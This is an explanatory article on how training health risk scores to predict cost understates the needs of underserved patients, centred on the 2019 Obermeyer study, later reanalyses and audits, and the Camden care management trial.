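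Alternatively, the Black doctors in the trial may have been more persuasive with everyone, which is hard to rule out with only fourteen doctors. However, the result held after excluding the best-performing Black doctor and the worst-performing non-Black doctor, and patients rated both groups equally highly.

The trial shows how a spending gap can start even when price and transport are not obstacles. A man who declines a cholesterol test generates no bill for it. If his cholesterol is high, his record will also lack the diagnosis, and his insurer won't pay for a statin the next year. The trial measured uptake of free preventive care, not spending, so it doesn't show how large the gap is.

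### How much sicker patients must be to get the same score

The effect on a score follows from a short calculation. Let *H* be a patient's need, measured as a number of chronic conditions. Let *B* be 1 for patients in the underserved group and 0 for everyone else. A patient's cost is

*C* = *a* + *bH* − *dB* + *e*

Here *a* is the average cost of someone with no conditions in the better-served group, *b* is the cost each condition adds, and *d* is how much lower the underserved group's spending is at equal need. As in the earlier cost equation, *e* is random noise.

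Now take all patients with the same score. Assume that the score is calibrated on cost in both groups, so that underserved and better-served patients with this score have the same average cost. Assume also that their average residuals are the same. If *H₁* is the average need of the underserved patients with this score, *H₀* is that of the others, and *ē* is the shared average residual, then

*a* + *bH₁* − *d* + *ē* = *a* + *bH₀* + *ē*

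The terms *a* and *ē* cancel, which leaves

*H₁* − *H₀* = *d*/*b*

Suppose each condition adds *b* = $2,000 to spending and the shortfall is *d* = $1,800, close to the gap that Obermeyer and colleagues measured between Black and White patients. The underserved patients then have 1,800/2,000 = 0.9 more conditions than other patients with the same score.

To check this, let *a* be $1,000. A better-served patient with 3 conditions costs $1,000 + $6,000 = $7,000 on average, and an underserved patient with 3 conditions costs $5,200. An underserved patient's average cost reaches $7,000 only at 3.9 conditions. If a program enrolls everyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000, it will enroll a better-served patient with 3 conditions but not an underserved patient with 3.5.

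### When the assumptions fail

The two assumptions about the score rarely hold exactly. Let Δ*C* be the average cost of underserved patients at a given score minus that of the others, and let Δ*e* be the same difference in their residuals. Then the gap in need is

*H₁* − *H₀* = (*d* + Δ*C* − Δ*e*)/*b*

If underserved patients cost $1,000 less than others with the same score, Δ*C* is −$1,000 and the gap shrinks to 0.4 conditions. If they cost $1,800 less, the gap disappears, so a score can be badly calibrated on cost and still be fair on need.

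The residuals can differ because patients reach the same score in different ways. Suppose more of the better-served patients at a given score reached it by using an expensive hospital, so their average residual is $400 higher than the underserved patients'. Δ*e* is then −$400, and the gap grows to 1.1 conditions. If the underserved patients' average residual is $400 higher instead, the gap falls to 0.7.

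The shortfall may also grow with illness. If people with no conditions cost the same in both groups, but each condition adds $2,000 in the better-served group and only $1,500 in the underserved group, a better-served patient with 3 conditions costs as much as an underserved patient with 4, and one with 6 costs as much as an underserved patient with 8. The gap would be largest near the top of the ranking, where programs enroll patients.

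A group's *d* may vary in size and even in sign. Dean and colleagues note that delayed care can raise spending when an untreated problem becomes urgent, and the racial gaps they found varied by type of neighborhood. Where delay makes a group more expensive at equal need, *d* is negative and a score based on cost will rank its members too high. A developer therefore can't apply the $1,800 figure from one hospital's patients to everyone.

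Spending gaps can also exist between groups not defined by race, such as men and women. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) reports an audit of a model trained on cost using the inputs from the 2019 study. The model's output, converted into a predicted number of conditions, overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. Men had lower spending for their level of illness, so they were the group with *B* = 1 in the notation above. One plausible reason for the gap is that pregnancy and gynecological care generate bills without adding to a count of chronic conditions. The commercial score from the 2019 study showed a much smaller difference between women and men, of 0.11 conditions.

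### The same label with different inputs

A biased label doesn't always produce a biased ranking. Suppose a developer trains a model on the same costs but gives it *H* as its only input. An underserved patient with 3 conditions then gets the same score as anyone else with 3 conditions.

If underserved patients make up a share *p* of the people at every level of need, the model's prediction is the average cost for that level:

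*a* + *bH* − *pd*

With *p* = 25%, the model subtracts $450 from everybody. The table compares this model with one whose inputs let it predict each group's average cost correctly.

| Patient | Conditions | Average cost | Score when predictions match each group's cost | Score when *H* is the only input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-served | 3 | $7,000 | $7,000 | $6,550 |
| Underserved | 3 | $5,200 | $5,200 | $6,550 |
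| Underserved | 3.9 | $7,000 | $7,000 | $8,350 |

The model that uses only *H* overpredicts the underserved patients' costs by $1,350 and underpredicts the others' by $450. These errors add up to $1,800, which is exactly the miscalibration needed to remove the gap in need. If *p* changes with illness, the weight on each condition changes too, but equally ill patients still get equal scores.

Real models usually have inputs that reflect past use of care as well as illness. Last year's spending is the clearest example, because the shortfall *d* has already reduced it. Suppose a score is a weighted average of a need-based prediction and last year's cost, with weight *w* on the latter. At equal need, an underserved patient's score is lower by *wd*. With equal residuals, underserved patients then have *wd*/*b* more need at the same score. In our example, this difference is zero if *w* = 0, 0.45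 conditions if *w* = 0.5 and the full 0.9 if *w* = 1.

Wallace and colleagues built a score that comes fairly close to using only *H*. They predicted spending from age, sex, eligibility category and recorded conditions, without race or past spending. In nearly every tenth of the score, Black enrollees cost less than White enrollees. We would expect this pattern from the model in the last column of the table. An analyst who saw only these costs might conclude that the score was biased in favor of Black patients.

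Recorded conditions are an imperfect measure of need because they come from bills. Wallace and colleagues warn that Black enrollees use fewer services and so have fewer documented conditions than White enrollees in the same health. If records miss, on average, half a condition more for underserved patients than for others, underserved patients will be half a condition sicker on average than others with the same score. This error comes from the inputs and would remain even if the label were perfect.

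Other inputs have similar problems. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* reports that, in the records of 522,105 primary care patients, the availability and detail of family history differed by sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of laboratory tests in which information about the process of care predicted three-year survival better than patients' physiology did. Including such information can make a model more accurate, but it also reflects who could get care.

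### Why leaving race out doesn't solve the problem

The algorithm in the 2019 study did not use race, but its inputs included detailed past costs, procedures and medications, which reflect differences in care. More emergency visits and fewer specialist visits, for example, would give a model some information about a patient's race.

Adding race to a cost model can make the ranking worse. A regression given both *H* and *B* will estimate *a* + *bH* − *dB*, which subtracts $1,800 from the score of every underserved patient. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* warns that using membership in marginalized groups to predict spending can reinforce inequities in the data.

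Including race in a model can help when the main problem is that another input is badly recorded. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, predicted colorectal cancer over ten years among 77,836 adults. A recorded family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for White participants but had no detectable effect for Black participants, probably in part because their family histories were less complete. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. When the model included race and allowed the weight on family history to differ between the groups, Black participants made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%.

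The label in that study was a cancer diagnosis or death, which the researchers took partly from cancer registries and death records. Zink and colleagues caution that race adjustment may not help when the label is biased. Whether to include race therefore depends on what is wrong with the data, and always excluding it won't protect patients from a biased cost label.

### Why accuracy checks miss the error

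*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes bias from mismeasured proxies as harder to detect than other forms of algorithmic bias. Developers normally test a cost model by comparing its predictions with actual costs, and a biased score can do very well on that test. In the calculation above, calibration on cost by group, which sounds like a check for fairness, was one of the assumptions that produced the gap of 0.9 conditions.

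Measures of overall accuracy hardly register the problem. Suppose one model predicts cost from *H* alone and another from *H* and *B*. The second has a lower average squared error, by

*d*²*p*(1 − *p*) = 1,800² × 0.25 × 0.75 = 607,500

This is small relative to the variance of spending, which is 400 million if the standard deviation is $20,000. The difference in *R*² would be about 0.15 percentage points, say between 20.00% and 20.15%. An evaluator could easily overlook it, and one who noticed it would choose the second model, which ranks underserved patients too low.

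The same conflict appears outside health spending. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) compares several models' predictions against both a proxy label and the true outcome. The models with lower error on the proxy had higher error on the true outcome. In most applications nobody has recorded the true outcome, so the only available comparison is the misleading one against the proxy.

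Some fairness methods have the same weakness. *Equalized odds*, a common one, requires a model to have the same false positive and false negative rates in each group. If the label is high cost, a very ill patient who received little care counts as a correct negative when the model leaves her out. *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* (Basu, Hammarlund and colleagues, 2021) shows that imposing equalized odds can increase discrimination when the label has measurement error. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that reviewers should ask whether the target and label are adequate before comparing groups on any fairness measure.

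### How a score can affect the next year's data

Using a score to guide care also changes the bills and diagnoses that developers may use to train later models. Suppose a care management program adds $1,000 a year in primary care and home help to each enrolled patient's bills. Among patients with the same need, it enrolls 20% of the better-served group and 10% of the underserved group. Average spending rises by $200 in the better-served group and $100 in the underserved group, so *d* grows from $1,800 to $1,900. A new model calibrated on these costs would have a gap of 0.95 conditions instead of 0.9.

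The feedback could also go the other way. If the program prevented enough hospital stays to save $1,000 per enrolled patient, *d* would fall to $1,700. But enrolled patients also see clinicians more often, which gives clinicians more chances to record their illnesses. The inputs would then reflect more of the better-served group's need, whether its costs rose or fell.

Payments to health plans can also contribute to unequal spending. Wallace and colleagues explain that risk adjustment sets payment weights from current spending. If a group's unmet need keeps spending on its common conditions low, plans are paid too little to treat them, which can help keep spending low. They also warn that predicting the group's low spending more accurately could reduce payments to the plans that serve it.

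Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Obermeyer and colleagues measured this feedback. Wallace and colleagues had only one year of data. Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether the care program had changed the health outcomes they were comparing with the score, and ruled out a large effect in the year they studied. That check didn't cover enrollment's effect on later bills or on models trained on them. Measuring the feedback would require following the spending gap at equal need for several years before and after health systems adopted a score, preferably alongside similar systems that didn't use one.

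## The 2019 study of a commercial algorithm

Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues came across the bias while studying the effects of care management programs, according to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019). Routine checks on a large hospital's data showed that Black patients generally had lower risk scores than equally sick White patients.

Researchers outside a company can usually see only a commercial algorithm's scores, so they have to guess why it goes wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues also had this algorithm's inputs, knew the label it was trained to predict, and could compare its scores with patients' later costs and health. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

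### The patients and the test

The study covers primary care patients whom one academic hospital treated under risk-based contracts between 2013 and 2015. Such contracts make a hospital bear part of the financial risk of its patients' care. The study included 6,079 Black patients, observed over 11,929 patient-years, and 43,539 White patients, observed over 88,080 patient-years. All had insurance, 71.2% through commercial plans and 28.8% through Medicare. Their average age was 50.9, and 63% were women.

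The study took patients' race from hospital records, which rely on what patients report. It classed anyone who identified as Black as Black, and classed patients as White only if they reported no other race or ethnicity. This allows a clean comparison between two groups, but it can't show whether the bias differs for people with more than one racial or ethnic identity.

White patients outnumbered Black patients by about seven to one. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the ratio isn't a problem because it reflects the data that exist. The imbalance makes the estimates for Black patients less precise, but the main difference in health was still much too large to be explained by chance (*P* < 0.001).

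The hospital's two thresholds were the 97th percentile for automatic identification and the 55th for referral to a doctor. To see whether the score treated the two groups alike, Obermeyer and colleagues tested its calibration by group:

*E*[*Y* | *R*, Black] = *E*[*Y* | *R*, White]

Here *R* is a patient's score, *Y* is an outcome in the year the score is meant to predict, and *E* is an average. The researchers ran the test once with cost as the outcome, using insurance claims, and once with health, using the diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs in medical records.

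### Similar costs, different health

The algorithm predicted cost well. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. If anything, the score slightly underpredicted Black patients' costs.

The algorithm's risk scores understated Black patients' health needs relative to those of White patients. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

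Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney disease and anemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar. These are projections, not deaths they observed among the hospital's patients. The cholesterol evidence is probably the weakest of the five, since average LDL in the whole sample was almost the same for Black and White patients (103.0 and 103.4 mg/dl).

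The two results differ because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Spending on Black patients was also lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

Overall, Black patients cost more than White patients, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions*, the conference abstract, explains that Black patients were sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions compared with 1.20, which raised their costs. Lower spending on Black patients than on equally sick White patients partly offset that increase.

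These figures allow a rough check of the formula for the gap in need, (*d* + Δ*C* − Δ*e*)/*b*. Black patients cost $902 more overall despite the shortfall of $1,801, so their additional illness must have added about $2,703. That comes to *b* = $3,861 for each condition, since they had 0.7 more conditions. Taking Δ*C* as $1,482, the difference in cost in the top 5% of scores, and assuming equal residuals, the formula gives

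(1,801 + 1,482)/3,861 = 0.85 conditions

The measured gap at the 97th percentile was 1.0. The calculated gap is fairly close to this, given that the calculation assumes a straight-line relationship and applies averages from the whole sample to its sickest patients.

Counting the Black patients whom the score selected would not have revealed any of this. Black patients' scores were slightly higher on average (the 52nd percentile, compared with the 50th), and they made up 17.7% of the patients above the 97th percentile but only 11.9% of the sample. Since they were considerably sicker, a fair score would have selected even more of them.

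### Whom the doctors enrolled

A high score didn't guarantee a place in the program. Enrolled patients made up only 1.3% of the observations in the sample, and enrollment also depended on factors such as the patient's clinic, nursing home residence, and continuous insurance coverage. Doctors received background information that could in principle have helped them correct errors in the score.

In practice, doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this with a simulation that kept the enrollment rate at each percentile of the score but chose patients at random within each percentile, which gave 18.3%. They conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias, but the difference of under one percentage point could easily be chance (*P* = 0.83).

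Doctors didn't choose patients with more chronic conditions, either. The enrolled patients accounted for 3.3% of all active conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% for the random selection. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each percentile would have raised this to 6.4% and made the program 26.9% Black. Doctors may have had good reasons that don't show up in a count of conditions, such as whether a patient wanted to take part. Still, these results suggest that clinical judgment doesn't make the score's bias harmless. The score also limited which patients doctors were asked to consider, because patients below the 55th percentile weren't referred to them.

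Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a different objection in Nature, arguing that auditors should compare an algorithm with human decisions before concluding that it makes things worse. In his team's unpublished comparisons in public health, criminal justice and education, the algorithms were biased, but less so than people. The 2019 study doesn't allow this comparison, because the hospital's doctors had the scores when they made their decisions, and nobody knows whom they would have enrolled without them. The study can still show that the score underestimates Black patients' needs, but not that it made access to the program less equal than before.

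### What the swap simulation means

The study's best-known result is that the Black share of automatically identified patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% without the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated this with a simulation that compared White patients above the 97th-percentile cutoff with Black patients below it. Whenever the Black patient in a pair had more chronic conditions, that patient took the White patient's place. The swaps continued until the next two patients were equally sick.

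An invented program with four places shows how this works.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Before the swaps | After the swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | In | Out |
| White | 2 | In | Out |
| White | 5 | In | In |
| Black | 6 | In | In |
| Black | 7 | Out | In |
| Black | 4 | Out | In |
| Black | 2 | Out | Out |
| White | 6 | Out | Out |

The Black patient with seven conditions replaces the White patient with one, and the Black patient with four replaces the White patient with two. The swaps then stop, because the only Black patient still outside the group has two conditions and the White patient remaining in it has five. The Black share of the group rises from one in four to three in four.

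The White patient with six conditions is still outside the program, though she is sicker than one of the Black patients admitted to it. The procedure only replaces White patients with Black ones, so it cannot admit her. If the program had taken the four sickest people, two would have been Black and two White. The simulated share of Black patients is therefore higher than ranking everyone by illness would produce.

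The simulation also uses the conditions patients turned out to have during the year, which no model can know in advance. So the 46.5% figure measures how unequal the selection was at the cutoff and doesn't predict what a better label would achieve. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of its highest-risk patients were Black.

The exact figure also seems to depend on how the analysis was done. Mullainathan's undated slides, *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, give the result of the swaps as 36.1% and the difference in chronic illness as 28%. The conference abstract says only that the rate would more than double. The Black share would at least double in all three versions, so that result is more reliable than the exact percentage.

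In the published abstract, Obermeyer and colleagues write of an increase in the "percentage of Black patients receiving additional help". They mean the percentage of patients above the cutoff who are Black, but the phrase is often misread as the percentage of Black patients who get into the program. The Root, for example, made this mistake when it reported that a different algorithm had found 47 percent of the Black patients studied to be in need of extra care, compared with 18 percent for Optum's.

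Some arithmetic makes the difference clear. If 46.5% of Black patients were above the cutoff, they alone would be 5.5% of the sample, but only 3% of patients can be above the 97th percentile. Treating the cutoff as the top 3% of the study's patient-years gives these approximate figures:

| | Original score | After the swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of patients above the cutoff | 17.7% | 46.5% |
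| Share of Black patients who are above the cutoff | 4.5% | 11.7% |
| Share of White patients who are above the cutoff | 2.8% | 1.8% |

Even after the swaps, about 88% of Black patients would not be automatically identified. The figures measure automatic identification, not how many people would enroll.

### The manufacturer's replication and response

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted Optum, which their article doesn't name. The company then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the results. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

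That number is a total, so its size is hard to judge without knowing how many of the patients were Black. If 10% were, the average would be about 0.13 conditions per Black patient. That average would include everyone with a score, many of them healthy, so it isn't comparable with the gap of one condition among the hospital's highest-risk patients.

The replication is the best answer to the objection that the study covered only one hospital. The company that ran it used data on about 75 times as many patients, from across the country, and had no incentive to confirm the finding. The replication doesn't show how large the bias is in other places, and it didn't include people on Medicare or Medicaid.

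Optum's public response was more defensive. It thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", saying the cost model was just one of many pieces of information that customers were supposed to use, the most important being "the doctor's expertise". The hospital's program was meant to work that way, but the enrollment figures show that doctors' expertise changed its racial makeup very little.

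UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, also welcomed the study's "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database that also covers a letter of complaint from New York regulators. The model did predict cost well, as Obermeyer and colleagues reported.

Whether predicting cost accurately is a defense depends on what the score is for. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness are tests of whether a decision serves the decision-maker's goal. He imagines a company that promotes the employees it expects to contribute most to profits. Its algorithm passes over a Black employee because he is likely to have elderly relatives to care for. The algorithm is unbiased by the usual definitions because it maximizes profits as intended.

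Calibration on cost is a test of this kind, and it shows that the score is useful for forecasting spending. But the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs so that a program could manage them, and it failed at that. The conference abstract attributes the problem to the difference between what health care organizations optimize and what matters to society. It argues that the bias came from choosing cost as the label, not from measuring cost badly.

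Kasy would prefer to judge an algorithm by its effects on people's welfare. In the 2019 study, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that selection by the score left out sicker patients, but they didn't measure how much those patients would have gained from the program. Their argument, like the hospital's own selection, depends on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most.

Eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American. Obermeyer told Nature that the problem was how the whole health system approached the task, not one algorithm or company.

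Optum then worked with the researchers on a new label, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions by 84%. A summary that *Science* printed with the article overstates this result by saying that a label without cost "eliminates" the bias. Science for the People's *Racism In, Racism Out* objects that technical changes like this largely ignore the structural problems that caused the bias. A new label doesn't make it easier for a Black patient to see a specialist, but it can give more of the sickest patients a place in a care management program, which is a smaller but worthwhile goal. Obermeyer told *Nature* that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy, but deciding what the variable should be is hard.

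### Is a count of diagnoses a fair measure of need?

The study's main measure of health is a count of recorded diagnoses, which can miss more illness in patients who use less care. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year compared with 4.94), so the true gap in health at the same risk score may be larger than the measured gap.

The laboratory results and blood pressure readings help here because they don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis. A patient with an HbA1c of 9% has poorly controlled blood sugar whether or not anyone has recorded diabetes. But these measures exist only for patients who were tested.

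A more serious objection is that the count gives every condition the same weight. In this sample, Black patients were more likely than White patients to have high blood pressure (44% vs. 29%) and diabetes without complications (22% vs. 8%), while White patients were slightly more likely to have cancer or an irregular heartbeat. A patient with cancer may need a care manager more than a patient with two mild conditions does, so a score that ranks the cancer patient higher isn't necessarily biased.

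Obermeyer and colleagues found that spending on Black patients was $1,801 lower than on White patients with the same number of illnesses, and $1,144 lower than on White patients with the same specific illnesses. More than a third of the first gap therefore reflects which illnesses people had, and the rest is lower spending on Black patients with the same diagnoses. The $1,144 figure may understate the shortfall, because laboratory results suggest that Black patients often had more severe forms of the same illness, which would normally cost more to treat.

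### Reanalyses of the released data

The hospital's records are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic version that approximately preserves the statistical relationships between patients' characteristics. Other researchers have used it to check the explanation.

The audit in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* compared women and men, and also looked for groups of patients for whom a model mispredicted the number of chronic conditions. A new model trained on cost made errors for the same groups as the commercial score. A model trained to predict chronic conditions from the same inputs was within 0.25 conditions in every group. This is good evidence that the problem was caused by the cost label rather than by something peculiar to Optum's method.

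*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for choosing between labels before training a full model. The paper reports that a sample of only 1,024 patients from these data, balanced by race, was enough to identify the label with the least bias. Neither reanalysis adds new patients, so neither can show whether the same thing happens elsewhere.

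### The Medical Expenditure Panel Survey

Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, looked for the pattern in a national sample. The federal survey interviews households five times over two years about their health, care and spending. Singh and Ramamurthy compared non-Hispanic Black and White respondents' health in 2015 with their spending in 2016. They measured health partly by a count of "priority conditions", which include high blood pressure, diabetes, cancer and stroke.

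In 2016, 10.7% of White respondents were in the costliest tenth of the population, compared with 7.1% of Black respondents. Within that group, Black respondents had more conditions on average the year before than White respondents (3.8 compared with 3.5) and spent more nights in hospital during 2016 (4.91 compared with 2.61).

Singh and Ramamurthy then trained a logistic regression on respondents from 2014 and 2015 to predict who would be in the costliest tenth, and applied it to the later group. Its inputs were demographic details, diagnoses, people's ratings of their own health, and limitations such as poor hearing. They left out past spending, income and employment. Among the tenth of people with the highest scores, the results were similar to those in the actual spending data:

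| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group in the top tenth of scores | 10.7% | 6.8% |
| Priority conditions | 4.89 | 5.18 |
| Self-rated physical health (1 is excellent, 5 is poor) | 3.55 | 3.90 |
| Emergency visits in the following year | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Hospital nights in the following year | 1.32 | 2.58 |
| Spending in the following year | $17,800 | $16,200 |

The model was less likely to select Black respondents, and those it did select were sicker. This agrees with the 2019 study, but the evidence is weaker. The gap in conditions was about 6%, compared with 26.3% at the hospital's cutoff, and Singh and Ramamurthy report no margins of error. In the earlier group of respondents, Black and White people in the costliest tenth had almost the same number of conditions (3.74 and 3.69).

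Black respondents overall also reported slightly fewer conditions than White respondents (1.8 compared with 1.97), although they rated their health as worse. The model may have selected fewer of them partly because they reported fewer conditions, which could reflect better health or missed diagnoses. Unlike Optum's model, this one also used race as an input, so it could lower Black respondents' scores directly.

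Singh and Ramamurthy also tried to correct the model without replacing the cost label. They used *reweighing*, which changes how much each person in the training data counts so that race and high spending are no longer associated. The new model selected 11% of Black respondents and 9.9% of White respondents. The Black and White respondents it selected had similar numbers of conditions (4.84 and 4.96, respectively), but the Black respondents still spent more nights in hospital. Balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy on high spenders and on everyone else, fell from just under 73% to just over 71%. Singh and Ramamurthy say a direct measure of health would be preferable and offer reweighing for organizations that continue to predict spending.

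### A test that found no bias

Rode and Leida (2020) got a different result in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, which examined two other cost models, both sold by their employer, the actuarial firm Milliman. They scored people on traditional Medicare using 2016 claims, then counted the chronic conditions in those people's 2017 claims. Black beneficiaries were 66 years old on average and White beneficiaries were 72, so the main comparison matched 135,247 Black beneficiaries with the same number of White beneficiaries of similar ages.

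In the top 3% of scores from the machine-learning model, Black beneficiaries had an average of 21.5 chronic conditions and White beneficiaries had 21.7. In the top 3% from the regression model, both groups averaged 22.1. These counts are much higher than in the 2019 study because the people were older and the definition of a chronic condition was different. Rode and Leida drew 10,000 random samples from the matched data to see how much the results could vary by chance. The difference in the top 3% never exceeded 5%, so a gap like the 26.3% in the 2019 study would have been obvious.

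Rode and Leida suggest that their models avoided the bias because they don't use past spending and make little use of procedure codes. This is plausible, since Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found in the released data from the 2019 study that a cost model without past spending and demographic inputs selected more high-need patients and more Black patients than a model with them.

But Milliman's figures suggest another explanation. In the matched sample, Black beneficiaries cost $978 a month in 2017 and White beneficiaries cost $915, although they had nearly the same number of chronic conditions, 9.4 and 9.3. Black beneficiaries cost roughly $750 a year more at about the same level of recorded illness, whereas Black patients at the hospital in the 2019 study cost $1,801 less. A model trained on spending would not learn to predict lower costs for a group if its spending showed no shortfall.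 Milliman's models might have passed this test even with past spending as an input, and they might not pass it in a population like the hospital's.

The test also couldn't detect some of what the 2019 study found. Rode and Leida had no laboratory results or blood pressure readings, so they couldn't compare how severe people's illnesses were. They also excluded people who already had end-stage kidney disease. Both the scores and the measure of health came from claims, and Rode and Leida acknowledge that their analysis doesn't capture undiagnosed conditions. If Black beneficiaries had more of these, they could have been sicker than White beneficiaries with the same score and the same number of recorded conditions.

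## Defining need and choosing data that measure it

Rode and Leida's favorable assessment of the Milliman models depends on treating a count of diagnoses in claims as a measure of need. Anyone who audits or redesigns a score also has to choose a measure of need, but first has to decide what the score should predict. Care management staff might want to know how ill a patient will be, how much the program would help her, or how much she will cost. A score can predict one of these well and the others badly.

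### Three targets, three rankings

Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* that patients with high predicted costs may have little to gain from care management. A patient in a coma on a ventilator can't use it yet, and a patient at a large cancer center may already have someone coordinating her care. A patient who has just started insulin may cost much less, but help at that point could prevent serious complications. The three invented patients in this table illustrate the same point.

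| Patient | Active chronic conditions | Chance of an emergency hospital stay without the program | Chance with the program | Cost next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with advanced cancer whose cancer center coordinates her care | 7 | 60% | 58% | $60,000 |
| Man whose $80,000 drug keeps a rare disease under control | 2 | 10% | 9% | $85,000 |
| Woman who has just started insulin and can't get her insurer to approve the supplies | 4 | 30% | 15% | $12,000 |

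If the program has one place, ranking patients by illness gives it to the woman with cancer, ranking by cost gives it to the man with the rare disease, and ranking by benefit gives it to the woman on insulin, who ranks last by cost. The woman with cancer has the greatest need, but she already gets most of the care that could relieve it.

The benefit to patient *i* is the difference between two chances of an emergency stay:

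*gᵢ* = *sᵢ*(0) − *sᵢ*(1)

*sᵢ*(0) is her chance without the program, and *sᵢ*(1) is her chance with it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person in the same year, because she either joins or doesn't. To estimate *g*, researchers have to compare similar patients inside and outside the program, preferably after assigning them at random. Predicting need is easier because it doesn't require this comparison.

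Lower spending isn't good evidence that patients benefited. *Cost impact of chronic care management services in a large multi-specialty practice* evaluates a Medicare service by its effect on spending, but notes that some of the reduction may reflect patients getting too little care.

### When the neediest benefit most

If the neediest patients benefit most, choosing patients is purely a prediction problem, as Autor (2025) explains in the lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*. That assumption holds if the program prevents the same share of bad outcomes for everyone. For example, if it prevented 20% of emergency stays in each row of the table, the benefits would be 12, 2 and 6 percentage points, and patients at higher risk would benefit more.

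In the table, however, the program prevents about 3% of stays for the woman with cancer, 10% for the man and 50% for the woman on insulin. The order changes because the program works much better for someone at moderate risk. Need still matters, since a program can't prevent more emergency stays than would have happened without it. Someone with almost no risk therefore has almost nothing to gain, and someone at very high risk may also gain little.

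### The Camden trial

The best-known test of care management for very needy patients took place in Camden, New Jersey, where more than a third of residents lived in poverty. The Camden Coalition's program had become a national model after a 2011 profile in the *New Yorker*. Its staff searched daily hospital records for adults with at least two chronic conditions and another admission in the previous six months. To qualify, patients also had to have at least two other difficulties, such as homelessness, drug use, or taking five or more medicines. Those who qualified accounted for about 0.5% of the city's population and 11% of its hospital spending.

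Between June 2014 and September 2017, recruiters enrolled 800 hospital patients and randomly assigned half to the program and half to usual care. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited the program's patients at home, went with them to appointments, checked their blood pressure and blood sugar, and helped them apply for benefits. Patients received 7.6 home visits on average, and half stayed in the program for more than three months.

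The researchers published the results in 2020, using hospital records for 782 of the patients. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the program group and 61.7% of the control group had been readmitted. After adjustment for small differences between the groups, the program's estimated effect was a 0.8-percentage-point increase in readmissions (95% confidence interval −6.0 to 7.6), so a modest benefit is still possible. The trial also found no effect on deaths, days in hospital or hospital payments, and no sign that patients with fewer earlier admissions did better than those with more.

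The share of the program's patients with a hospital admission fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrollment and the six months after, but it fell by about as much in the control group. This is regression to the mean, and without the control group it would have made the program look very successful. Evaluators of similar programs still risk mistaking it for an effect. *A Novel Intervention for Medicaid Beneficiaries with Complex Needs* reports that emergency visits fell by 52% and inpatient visits by 26% after patients joined another program. The program may have caused some of that drop, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much.

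The Camden trial is strong evidence that great need doesn't guarantee a benefit. It is weaker evidence about cost-based scores, because staff selected patients by recent admissions and complexity instead of predicted spending. It also included no patients with moderate needs, so it can't show whether they would have benefited more.

### Why readmissions didn't fall

In *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination*, a later analysis of the trial, Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues (2024) asked whether the program had failed to connect patients with doctors or had connected them without keeping them out of hospital. They linked 561 of the trial's patients to Medicaid records. In the control group, 27.1% saw a doctor or other clinician at an office within 14 days of leaving hospital. The program raised that share by 15.3 percentage points, mostly through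 primary care, and some of the difference lasted for a year. But they found no detectable reduction in these patients' readmissions or emergency visits.

This makes poor delivery a less likely explanation, though staff met both of the program's goals for prompt visits only 28% of the time, and Finkelstein and colleagues couldn't measure how good the visits were. Jeffrey Brenner, the Coalition's founder, thought coordination was necessary but couldn't make up for missing services such as housing.

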